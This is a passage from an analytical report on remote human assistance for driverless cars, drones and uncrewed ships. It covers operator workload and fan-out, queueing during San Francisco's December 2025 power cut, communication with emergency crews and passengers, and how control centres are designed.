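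Fatigue rules vary too. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks, but its letter doesn't specify how long the breaks are. Both companies have procedures for removing or resting tired staff. None of the letters includes error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether these arrangements work.

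The auditing company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's programme in 2025, including its training and daily operations. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices follow the AVSC's guidance and count as assistance rather than remote driving. An audit like this can show that a company follows its procedures, but it doesn't measure how many of the answers given to vehicles are wrong.

### Who is driving?

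The companies argue that software is driving if it performs the whole "dynamic driving task", the industry's term for steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road from moment to moment, and that the agent only advises it. Some outside commentators agree. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the agent's work to air traffic control, and the car website The Autopian, after speaking to Waymo, says that no human drives Waymo's robotaxis.

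The comparison with air traffic control supports only part of the companies' case. Controllers don't fly aircraft, but their mistakes can cause crashes, so countries license and supervise controllers.

Koopman's test of responsibility is whether a remote person's decision can hurt someone, not whether that person has a steering wheel. Remote agents may have to judge whether a light is red, whether a shape is a pedestrian or whether a car can safely move after a crash. Waymo describes an agent's answer as "just one additional input", but in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also an input.

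Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* describes a hypothetical shuttle on a fixed track, whose only driving task is to stop and go at traffic lights. If the shuttle relies on a remote person to tell it the colour of the light, that person is making its only driving decision.

An ordinary robotaxi is different because its software does a lot of other driving while the agent answers one question. Koopman's suggestion that such a car might drop to "Level 2" automation during a request fits poorly, because Level 2 requires a person to supervise the driving continuously, and Waymo's agents do not. It seems more accurate to say that the agent has a safety-critical job but is not the driver. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* allows for this by listing six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker (the role of the agent in Austin), responder, standby and maintainer.

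It remains unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving, even when the car followed bad advice. He advises against blaming agents, who could be held responsible for the failures of a system they barely control. Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* criticises Markey's investigation for paying too little attention to the issue.

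The investigation pressed the companies on how often people intervene, and all seven refused to publish a figure. Waymo called its numbers trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. May Mobility warned that companies' figures are not comparable. According to Futurism's *Assuming Control*, Cummings suspects another motive and told Wired that companies have an incentive to keep remote operations "under wraps".

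Waymo has a point about raw counts. A cleanliness check and a question about a school bus would each count as one request, and a company could lower its figure by making its cars ask less often, even when they should ask. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan, a measure that avoids part of this problem. Companies that log and audit their agents' answers could also report, for each type of request, how many answers were wrong and how many of those the car followed.

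## How many machines can one person look after?

The number of vehicles one agent can serve depends largely on how often each vehicle requests help, a figure that all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey. It otherwise depends on how long each answer takes. Robotics researchers combined the two in a simple formula more than twenty years ago, and later work has mostly lowered its estimates.

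### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

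Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and each interaction takes one minute, the fan-out is 10. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

Real operators rarely work in such a regular rotation. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people have to remember what each robot was doing, so interactions take longer as the number of robots grows. Neglect time also varies for the same robot. It is shorter in cluttered surroundings and when operators step in early because they don't trust the robot. A designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, but this may not get more work done.

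The formula also ignores waiting. The robotics professor Missy Cummings worked on this problem with Paul Mitchell. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for the operator:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits two minutes for attention, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

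Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Including the waiting time cut the estimated fan-out in the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the planning display. The cut was smallest for a display that automatically armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

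The operators who struggled most had a display that predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Every operator looked after four drones, so the experiment estimated capacity from timings rather than by adding drones until performance fell.

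*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots one operator can handle. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator believes it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the operator handles in practice. For example, a remote operator who checks a reliable ship every two minutes wastes time that another ship may need.

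Experiments that varied the number of machines found very different limits. In the ship simulation by Veitch and colleagues, people did worse with three vessels than with one. In another simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight, and their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations with 1 to 12 aircraft per operator. The MUNIN trials gave each operator six ships but did not test fewer, so they can't show whether six was too many.

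These limits apply to particular tasks and are hard to transfer to a robotaxi centre. More generally, Cummings and Mitchell report from several studies that operators perform worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

### Current ratios

Waymo had 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars per agent. If a third of the cars were charging or in a depot, there were about 29 cars on the road per agent. The 70 include the team for collisions and emergencies, so fewer people were free for ordinary requests. Seventy is the number on duty at one time, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes it as the number of agents Waymo employs. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time staff.

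Waymo's fleet had grown to almost 4,000 cars by August, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). With the same 70 agents, that would be about 57 cars each, but Waymo may well have added staff.

Chinese companies report similar or lower ratios. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives WeRide's figures, and Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) gives the latest for Pony.ai.

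| Fleet | Vehicles per remote operator |
|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40, up from 10 a year earlier |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia, early 2026 | 3 |
| Pony.ai, September 2026 | 30, up from 20 |

The ratio depends heavily on local conditions. Going by its two figures, WeRide needs far more people per car in Saudi Arabia than in its fleet as a whole. Operators' work also differs between companies. Elektroniktidningen describes operators who talk to passengers as well as advising the car, while Waymo has a separate team for riders.

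The ratio also doesn't show how often cars need help or how long each answer takes. Suppose two companies each have 40 cars per agent. At the first, each car needs help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, so the agent is busy for 20 minutes of every hour. At the second, each car needs help three times an hour and an answer takes a minute, so the agent has two hours of work to do every hour.

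A rising ratio of machines to people may mean that the software has improved or that the company has cut staff. Companies have a financial reason to raise it either way. According to Huxiu, a higher ratio and cheaper hardware brought Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen and Guangzhou to break-even.

### One queue on two different days

A worked example with assumed numbers shows how a well-staffed centre can fail. A fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, each car sends one request for advice an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. The car stands still until it receives the answer.

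The fleet sends 1,000 requests an hour, which take 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours, of agents' time, so about 8 agents are busy on average. Nine agents could keep up in theory, but if requests arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 34 seconds. With 12 agents, the average wait is between one and two seconds, and each agent is busy 69% of the time, just under the 70% threshold. Twelve agents are enough, and each looks after 83 cars.

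Then something happens across the city that makes each moving car send ten requests an hour. At first, the 1,000 cars send requests at a rate of 10,000 an hour, but the 12 agents can answer only 1,440, or 120 each. The queue grows, and the cars in it stand still and send no new requests. The queue stops growing when only 144 cars are still moving, because together they send 1,440 requests an hour. The other 856 are standing in the street, and agents are helping 12 of them.

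| | Ordinary hour | During the event |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car per hour | 1 | 10 |
| Agents busy if every car kept moving | 8.3 | 83 |
| Requests that 12 agents can answer per hour | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Cars moving | About 990 | 144 |
| Cars standing | About 10 | 856 |

Each car now waits about 36 minutes for 30 seconds of attention, drives for an average of six minutes and gets stuck again. The jam builds up fast, with almost 700 cars standing after ten minutes. When the event ends and requests return to normal, the 12 agents still need about an hour to clear the queue.

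The ratio is 83 cars per agent on both days. When cars run into trouble independently, the hourly total rarely exceeds 1,100. A power cut, a flood or a large crowd gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once, and the planner could not have predicted that from the averages for ordinary days.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the area went dark. When a Waymo car requests confirmation at a dark signal, it waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. They had caused no serious trouble in earlier, smaller power cuts.

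The fullest account of that day is Waymo's (2026) report to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo reports no notable difficulty until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. It had been returning cars to its depot since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

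By then, the surge in requests had lasted 55 minutes, whereas the queue in the worked example is close to its worst after 20 minutes. Waymo's representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to finish their journeys, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The electricity company had also forecast that power would return sooner than it did.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts these stops, not individual cars. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo's count includes some caused by ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

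*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A quarter of them involved more than one vehicle. Stalled Waymo cars held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes and an ambulance for 40. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

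Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending the service stops new journeys but does not move a car already waiting at a junction.

The backlog may not explain everything. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge that Waymo describes, found a Waymo car in their way. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have been unable to receive an answer. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the number of agents on duty, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the delay came from the queue.

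Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is mostly right, since the cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times. But the rule that made cars wait in the road for a person's answer was also part of their design, and it caused them to block streets when answers were slow.

Waymo has since set up alerts that warn staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which tells cars there why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

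### How to keep the queue short

Solving the problem with more staff would take a lot of people very quickly. In the worked example, doubling the agents from 12 to 24 would keep 288 cars moving and leave 712 standing. The centre would need at least 84 agents to keep the whole fleet moving. Staff on call at home would arrive after most of the cars had stopped, but they could help clear the jam sooner. Sharing agents between cities helps if only one city has a problem, and Waymo's agents already serve its whole fleet.

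Cummings argued after the power cut that regulators should control how companies use remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Regulators could easily enforce a minimum number of agents per car, but that rule would not have distinguished the good day from the bad one in the example. They could instead limit how long a car may stand in traffic waiting for an answer, and require companies to show in a simulated surge that they can meet the limit.

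Ranking requests resolves the most harmful cases sooner but does not shorten the queue. A car in front of an ambulance should come before one beside an empty pavement, and a car blocking five others should come before those five. Smith notes that such ranking is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. The cars would have to report their positions and what is behind them, and the centre's software would have to combine the reports into one picture of the street.

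One answer can also serve many cars. When an agent marks a blackout region, that decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones, which no plausible number of extra staff could match. But a mistake would also reach hundreds of cars. If the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin had applied to a whole district, every Waymo car there could have passed a stopped bus. Power also tends to come back street by street, so the agent should tell the cars only that signals in the area may be dark. Each car should still check the signal in front of it, and the marking should expire unless someone renews it.

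Cutting needless requests works at any hour, but the reduction has to be large. If the cars in the example asked twice an hour during the event instead of ten times, 720 would keep moving and 280 would still get stuck. For 12 agents to keep up, each car would have to ask fewer than one and a half times an hour. Removing requests also removes checks by agents. How often agents answer "no" would be the best evidence of which checks are worth keeping. If they confirmed nearly every crossing at a dark signal, the question added little, but Waymo has not published how often they did.

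Even with these measures, some event will eventually overwhelm the agents, so where the cars wait matters most. A thousand cars waiting at the kerb would annoy their passengers, but a few dozen waiting in junctions can block buses and ambulances. A car approaching a dark signal could ask for confirmation a street earlier, while it can still turn off or park. If no answer comes within a set time, it could take the easiest legal exit, such as a turn into a side street. The dispatch software could also stop sending cars into an area as soon as answers there slow down. This has to happen automatically, because in the example hundreds of cars stop within minutes.

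None of this helps a car that has nowhere to pull over or whose software has failed. CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped working in Wuhan on 1 April 2026 with passengers inside. Crowds can also fill the places where a car might park. Small reports that Waymo's cars blocked junctions after the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours.

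The surest way to limit the number of stranded cars is to have fewer on the road when trouble starts. This works for forecast events such as storms and planned ones such as fireworks, but not for unexpected ones such as a substation fire. On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of heavy rain and suspended the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked traffic at a flooded junction and water disabled another, but this was a far smaller problem than the city had the previous December.

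## Who outside the control centre has to be told, and how?

A robotaxi that stops in a junction affects people outside its control centre, such as the ambulance crew behind it, the officer directing traffic, the passenger in the back and the tow-truck driver who has to find it. A human driver needs no special equipment to hear the siren, obey the officer's raised hand, reassure the passenger and tell the tow company where the car is. Ship captains use the radio and horn, and pilots talk to air traffic controllers. Without a driver or crew on board, designers have to replace each of these channels in both directions.

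### Police and fire crews

On 30 August 2025, crews led by the Woodside fire district fought a fire on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco (The Almanac, 2025). A Waymo car got stuck in the stopped traffic, and according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, the company's remote assistance staff could not get it moving. A Highway Patrol officer phoned Waymo and got permission to drive the car. The officer then drove it the wrong way off the freeway to a car park (The Almanac, 2025), about half an hour after the call for help, according to Blasting News (2026).

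An officer can normally direct a driver out by an unusual route with a few words and a gesture. Here the officer couldn't instruct the car directly and had to speak to the company by phone, then drive the car out. TechCrunch counted at least six cases in which emergency crews took control of a Waymo car and moved it out of traffic.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a backlog of requests left Waymo's cars standing at dark traffic signals, and the city could not get through to the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the city finally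 reached Waymo after the mayor phoned the company personally. At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper took full responsibility for the "communication gaps".

CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections that night, while Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) says that somebody had to move more than 60 cars. The second description fits Waymo's own figures better, because they show at most 63 long stops after which the car did not drive on by itself. Emergency crews may have moved only some of these cars. Carroll testified that police helped at four or more intersections by phoning the company, calling a tow truck or driving the cars themselves.

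Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse out and take another route. A human driver would have seen the ambulance crew waving and backed up, but the crew had no equally quick way to tell the robotaxi to move.

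In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* had already asked in August 2023 for cars to respond immediately to fire crews' directions. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that Carroll has since told federal officials that some things that had improved were "backsliding". None of this shows whether each car now causes more trouble than before, because Waymo's fleet has also grown quickly, but the total matters more to a fire crew than the rate per car.

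### The freeway ban of November 2026

Road crews and police also communicate with drivers through cones, signs, flashing lights and hand signals. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to act on these messages.

| Date | Message | Sender | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Signs and cones closing ramps and lanes | Road crews | 13 cars entered freeway construction zones |
| 8 May | A hand signal to stop | Police officer | A car stopped, then moved off too soon and collided with another vehicle |
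| 5 November | Closed lanes on US 101 | Road crew | Three cars drove into the construction zone |
| 6 November | Patrol cars slowing all lanes of I-280 | Highway Patrol | A car tried to pass them |

The first row comes from CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to Waymo's filing for that recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

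The manoeuvre on 6 November was a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, which creates a gap in the traffic ahead. There is no sign to explain this to drivers, but most work it out. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* reports that workers were standing on the freeway ahead. The patrol cars managed to block the robotaxi. If it had got past, the workers would have faced a car on a road they believed was empty.

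On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company pointed out that the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV's main objection was that they kept happening. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made in response to similar incidents in May.

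Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and that the filing on closed lanes lists 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Three of those incidents happened on 9 November, after the two that the DMV cited. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls, but it finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November.

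In the crash behind the hand-signal recall, the car stopped as the officer directed. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off into the path of another vehicle. The software seems to have treated the order as over once the officer was out of view. Unlike advice from a control centre, an officer's order to stop should stay in force until someone lifts it. If the car waits too long, an agent can check whether the officer has left.

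### Passengers

A control centre can talk to passengers through the car's speakers, but it cannot always tell why they don't answer. The Los Angeles Times describes a man who fell asleep on a six-minute trip home. A remote agent tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers but could not shake him awake, as a taxi driver could have, and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door almost an hour after the trip had ended.

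Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the agent cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025, though San Francisco has not released a figure.

The missing information is whether the passenger is breathing normally. A cabin sensor could perhaps measure this, and a louder alarm or a vibrating seat might wake more people. But a sensor that wrongly showed normal breathing for one of the three seriously ill passengers could do more harm than all the needless calls. Using the sensor only to rank calls at first, and still sending someone to each car, would be safer.

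The channel can also work well. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to a San Francisco hospital. After the car detected "unusual activity", an agent called to check on her and then contacted 911.

Passengers have more difficulty getting information to the software. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a freeway construction zone while police chased it. Slade saw the construction signs and the lights, but the car sped up, he told CBS News. A passenger in a taxi would have shouted at the driver to stop. Calling an agent takes longer, and the agent then has to understand the scene and respond to the car. A stop button for passengers would be faster, but on a freeway it would have to make the car look for a safe place to stop rather than brake immediately.

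Passengers also need to be able to trust what the centre tells them. *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* (Stumpf, July 2026) describes how Waymo's staff saw two 15-year-olds apparently shooting from a car and called the police. Staff then disabled the car and told the teenagers it was having trouble, which kept them inside until officers arrived. The gun fired gel pellets. The police praised the company, but if such tricks become well known, some passengers may ignore a genuine instruction to stay in a broken-down car on a busy road.

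### Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians

People on the road often settle who goes first with a nod, a wave or a flash of the headlights. If a driverless car cannot do this, others may misread it, as Google's early collisions at traffic lights suggest. The cheapest remedy is to make the car's movements clear, for instance by slowing early for a pedestrian instead of braking hard at the last moment.

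External lights and speech can add to this, but they are easy to misunderstand. If a car shows a green light to a pedestrian, a cyclist on the other side may also take it as permission to go. A safer light would show only what the car is doing, such as "stopped and waiting". Traffic noise, closed windows and language barriers make speech hard to understand. People also can't reply through a loudspeaker without a microphone, or to recorded messages like those the hospital robots play.

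A stopped driverless truck only has to warn approaching drivers that it is there. A human driver who stops on the shoulder of an American highway sets out warning triangles or flares behind the truck, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. Federal regulators have granted an exemption that allows warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A flashing beacon is easy to see on a straight road and starts working at once. If the truck has stopped beyond a bend or the top of a hill, though, a triangle placed well behind it warns drivers before they can see the truck. Safety campaigners told Land Line that the industry was getting a "hall pass". The best way to settle the argument would be to measure when approaching drivers slow down or change lanes with each kind of warning, including on bends.

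### Other ships

Ships' officers usually work out each other's intentions from the collision rules, lights, radar and changes of course. If they are still in doubt, they can call the other ship by VHF radio, as most of the officers in the experiment by Jose and colleagues wanted to do when two vessels were approaching. Officers also signal with the ship's horn. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", and five or more signal doubt about what the other ship is doing. An uncrewed ship can sound its horn automatically, but it needs microphones, and software or an operator, to recognise the reply.

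When someone radios an uncrewed ship, the ship's antenna receives the speech and a satellite link carries it to the control centre. The operator's answer returns by the same route, and the ship broadcasts it. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the distance alone adds about half a second to the wait for a reply, and processing adds more.

Only one person can talk at a time on a VHF channel, so even a slightly late reply can lead to blocked calls. The calling officer may assume that nobody heard and repeat the call just as the answer goes out, and the two transmissions then block each other. The operator may be watching several ships, and first has to work out which one the caller means. British guidance already warns officers against relying on radio to avoid collisions, partly because they can agree a manoeuvre with the wrong vessel. Talking also takes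 time, and in the earlier example of a ship meeting a ferry, the two vessels get about 260 metres closer during a 30-second conversation.

Porathe's proposal would make many of these calls unnecessary. An autonomous ship would use a shared chart to show people on other vessels its planned movements and the objects it has detected. The ferry's captain would see that the ship is due to turn right in three minutes and pass behind the ferry, so the captain can hold course.

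The detected objects may be even more useful than the plan. A fisherman who sees that his boat is missing from the chart knows the ship has probably not detected him, and can keep clear or call the control centre. Control centres usually have to catch a machine's errors using the machine's own data. With a shared chart, people who can see the real scene could catch some of them too.

The chart could also mislead. The crew of a boat that appears on it may assume they are safe even though the ship has misjudged the boat's course. If the ship changes its plan after the ferry has reacted to the old one, both may turn the same way. The chart should show when the ship last updated it, and the ship should avoid small, frequent changes of plan. Delay does less harm here than in conversation, because a planned turn stays valid for minutes. A kayaker may have no chart, and an attacker could publish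 a false one, so the collision rules and early, visible turns have to work without it. A fair trial would compare how early officers recognise what a ship plans to do and which objects it has missed, with and without the chart.

### Air traffic control

A drone that shares airspace with crewed aircraft usually relays radio calls between its pilot and air traffic control. The controller speaks on the ordinary frequency, and the drone sends the speech over its data link to the ground control station. The pilot repeats the instruction back, and the drone broadcasts the reply from its own position. The pilot then enters the new height or heading, and the drone carries it out.

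This arrangement lets the controller treat the drone much like any other aircraft, and lets nearby pilots hear where it is going. But over a satellite link, both the reply and the manoeuvre come late. Another pilot may start speaking before the reply arrives. A drone flying at 200 knots covers about 300 metres in three seconds, so a controller who does not know about the delay may leave too little room for the turn. An instruction such as "follow the aircraft ahead" doesn't work at all if the drone's cameras cannot find that aircraft.

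When the data link fails, the radio relayed through it fails too, so the pilot needs a phone number for the controllers. A permanent ground line between the control station and the controllers would be faster and would still work if the drone's link failed, but other pilots would not hear the conversation unless someone rebroadcast it on the frequency.

### Recovery crews

If a vehicle cannot move by itself, the people who collect it need to know where it is, whether it might drive off when they touch it, and whether passengers are inside. The control centre normally knows this, but if it has lost the link, it may have only the last position the vehicle reported, and the vehicle may have driven on to find a place to stop. A large identification number on each side and on the roof would let passers-by and police report the vehicle, and a label could explain how to make it safe.

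According to Blasting News, Waymo has its own roadside team and local towing partners, but declined to say how often it sends them out. In a citywide failure, these crews have to get through the same blocked streets as everyone else. They also need a list of cars ranked by urgency, which the city's dispatchers can help write because they know where ambulances are going. Smith argues that planning should involve local officials as well as companies, and should allow for lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews.

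### Which remedies help?

An emergency hotline depends on the staff who answer it. Jalopnik reports that officials complained of waiting up to three minutes to reach someone in ordinary cases. New California DMV rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait in San Francisco was more than 100 times that limit. Waymo says it now keeps a line open for large events.

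A fast answer is not enough if the person answering cannot move the car. On I-280, the officer reached Waymo but still had to drive the car. Regulators should also measure the time from the first call until the road is clear, including during a simulated power cut, when the hotline and the remote assistance queue both fill up.

Training helps crews use the other remedies. Waymo told the March hearing that it had trained 1,000 responders in San Francisco through an online programme, and Blasting News puts the worldwide total at over 30,000. Some fire crews near the I-280 incident had attended a joint training session. These figures don't measure whether training clears roads faster, and training does not help a dispatcher who is on hold. Vehicles and procedures also differ between companies. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that a firefighter on a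 four-minute response will not have time to look up which car it is. He wants one standard way to immobilise a car, open its doors and reach an agent.

Manual access has the most direct evidence, since officers have used it to clear roads. California's new rules require companies to provide it. But an officer has to leave other work, reach the car and get in, so it works better for one stalled car than for sixty. It also needs a steering wheel, which Zoox's robotaxi lacks. A safe alternative for such vehicles would be a theft-protected switch that lets an officer move them at walking pace.

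Digital closure notices could reach a whole fleet at once. Under the California rules, local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. This should work well for a fire that will last for hours. It is little help when a car is almost there, because at 100 km/h it covers more than three kilometres in two minutes. A traffic break moves along the road and may be over before anyone has drawn it on a map. Planned roadworks are easier to map, but the notice has to match the cones, and crews often shift them during the night. The rules are too new to show results, so cars still need to understand the cones and the officer in front of them.

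Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over during the power cut without phone service, and he blames regulators for requiring a connection. A car that pulls over by itself reduces the number of messages everyone has to send. But it may still park where a fire engine needs to go, and then the crew has to be able to move it.

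### Who pays?

Carroll told the hearing that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which she called untenable. When Waymo's Cooper described the training programme, Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, replied that the company seemed to expect responders to keep doing the work and was only offering to train them to do it better. Smith objects more broadly that cities such as San Francisco and Austin are subsidising the development of driverless cars, and that free help gives companies less reason to solve the problem themselves.

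Waymo replies that emergency crews asked to be able to move its cars, that it does not want this to become the default, and that it prefers its cars to leave the road by themselves. This explains why the feature exists but not who should pay when officers have to use it. Waymo's better argument is that human drivers also cost public services money when they break down, fall asleep at the wheel or drive drunk. A fair estimate of the cost of robotaxis would subtract the cost of the emergency calls they prevent, but the companies would have to publish how often crews help their cars.

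ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. ABC7's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) describes a supervisor's proposal for fines. A federal bill would require hotlines, electronic closures and enforceable performance standards, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

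Fines or fees for blocking a road would give companies a reason to staff their hotlines and send their own crews quickly. A fee for every medical call would be riskier. It would save cities money on calls where the passenger is only asleep, but it would also give agents a reason to delay calling 911 for a passenger who needs medical help.

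## How is a control centre designed and checked so that information gets through?

The two-function lever on the Predator B and the double question in Austin were both design decisions. Someone could have found either fault at a desk, months earlier, by asking what the person at the controls would need to know and how much time they would have. Much of the work of designing a control centre is asking these questions about every situation the machine may meet.

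The work goes best in this order:

1. Define the operating domain, including the traffic, the weather and the places where the data link works.
2. Assign each situation in the domain to the machine or to a person. If the machine has to act sooner than a person can take over, the situation belongs to the machine.
3. Analyse the tasks that fall to people, as NASA did for drone pilots.
4. List the information each task needs and the deadline for the task.
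5. Design the displays and set the staffing from that list. Two tasks that can fall due in the same minute need two people.
6. Rehearse failures with the people who will work there, including cases where the screen is wrong.
7. Record incidents once the centre is running, and go back to the first step when one of them does not fit the plan.

Hoem and colleagues found that none of the ship projects they reviewed had built a control centre or planned one in detail. They also report that at the start of 2021, the team behind AutoFerry, a small self-driving passenger ferry in Trondheim, had no settled plan for who would operate it or how that person would step in during an emergency.

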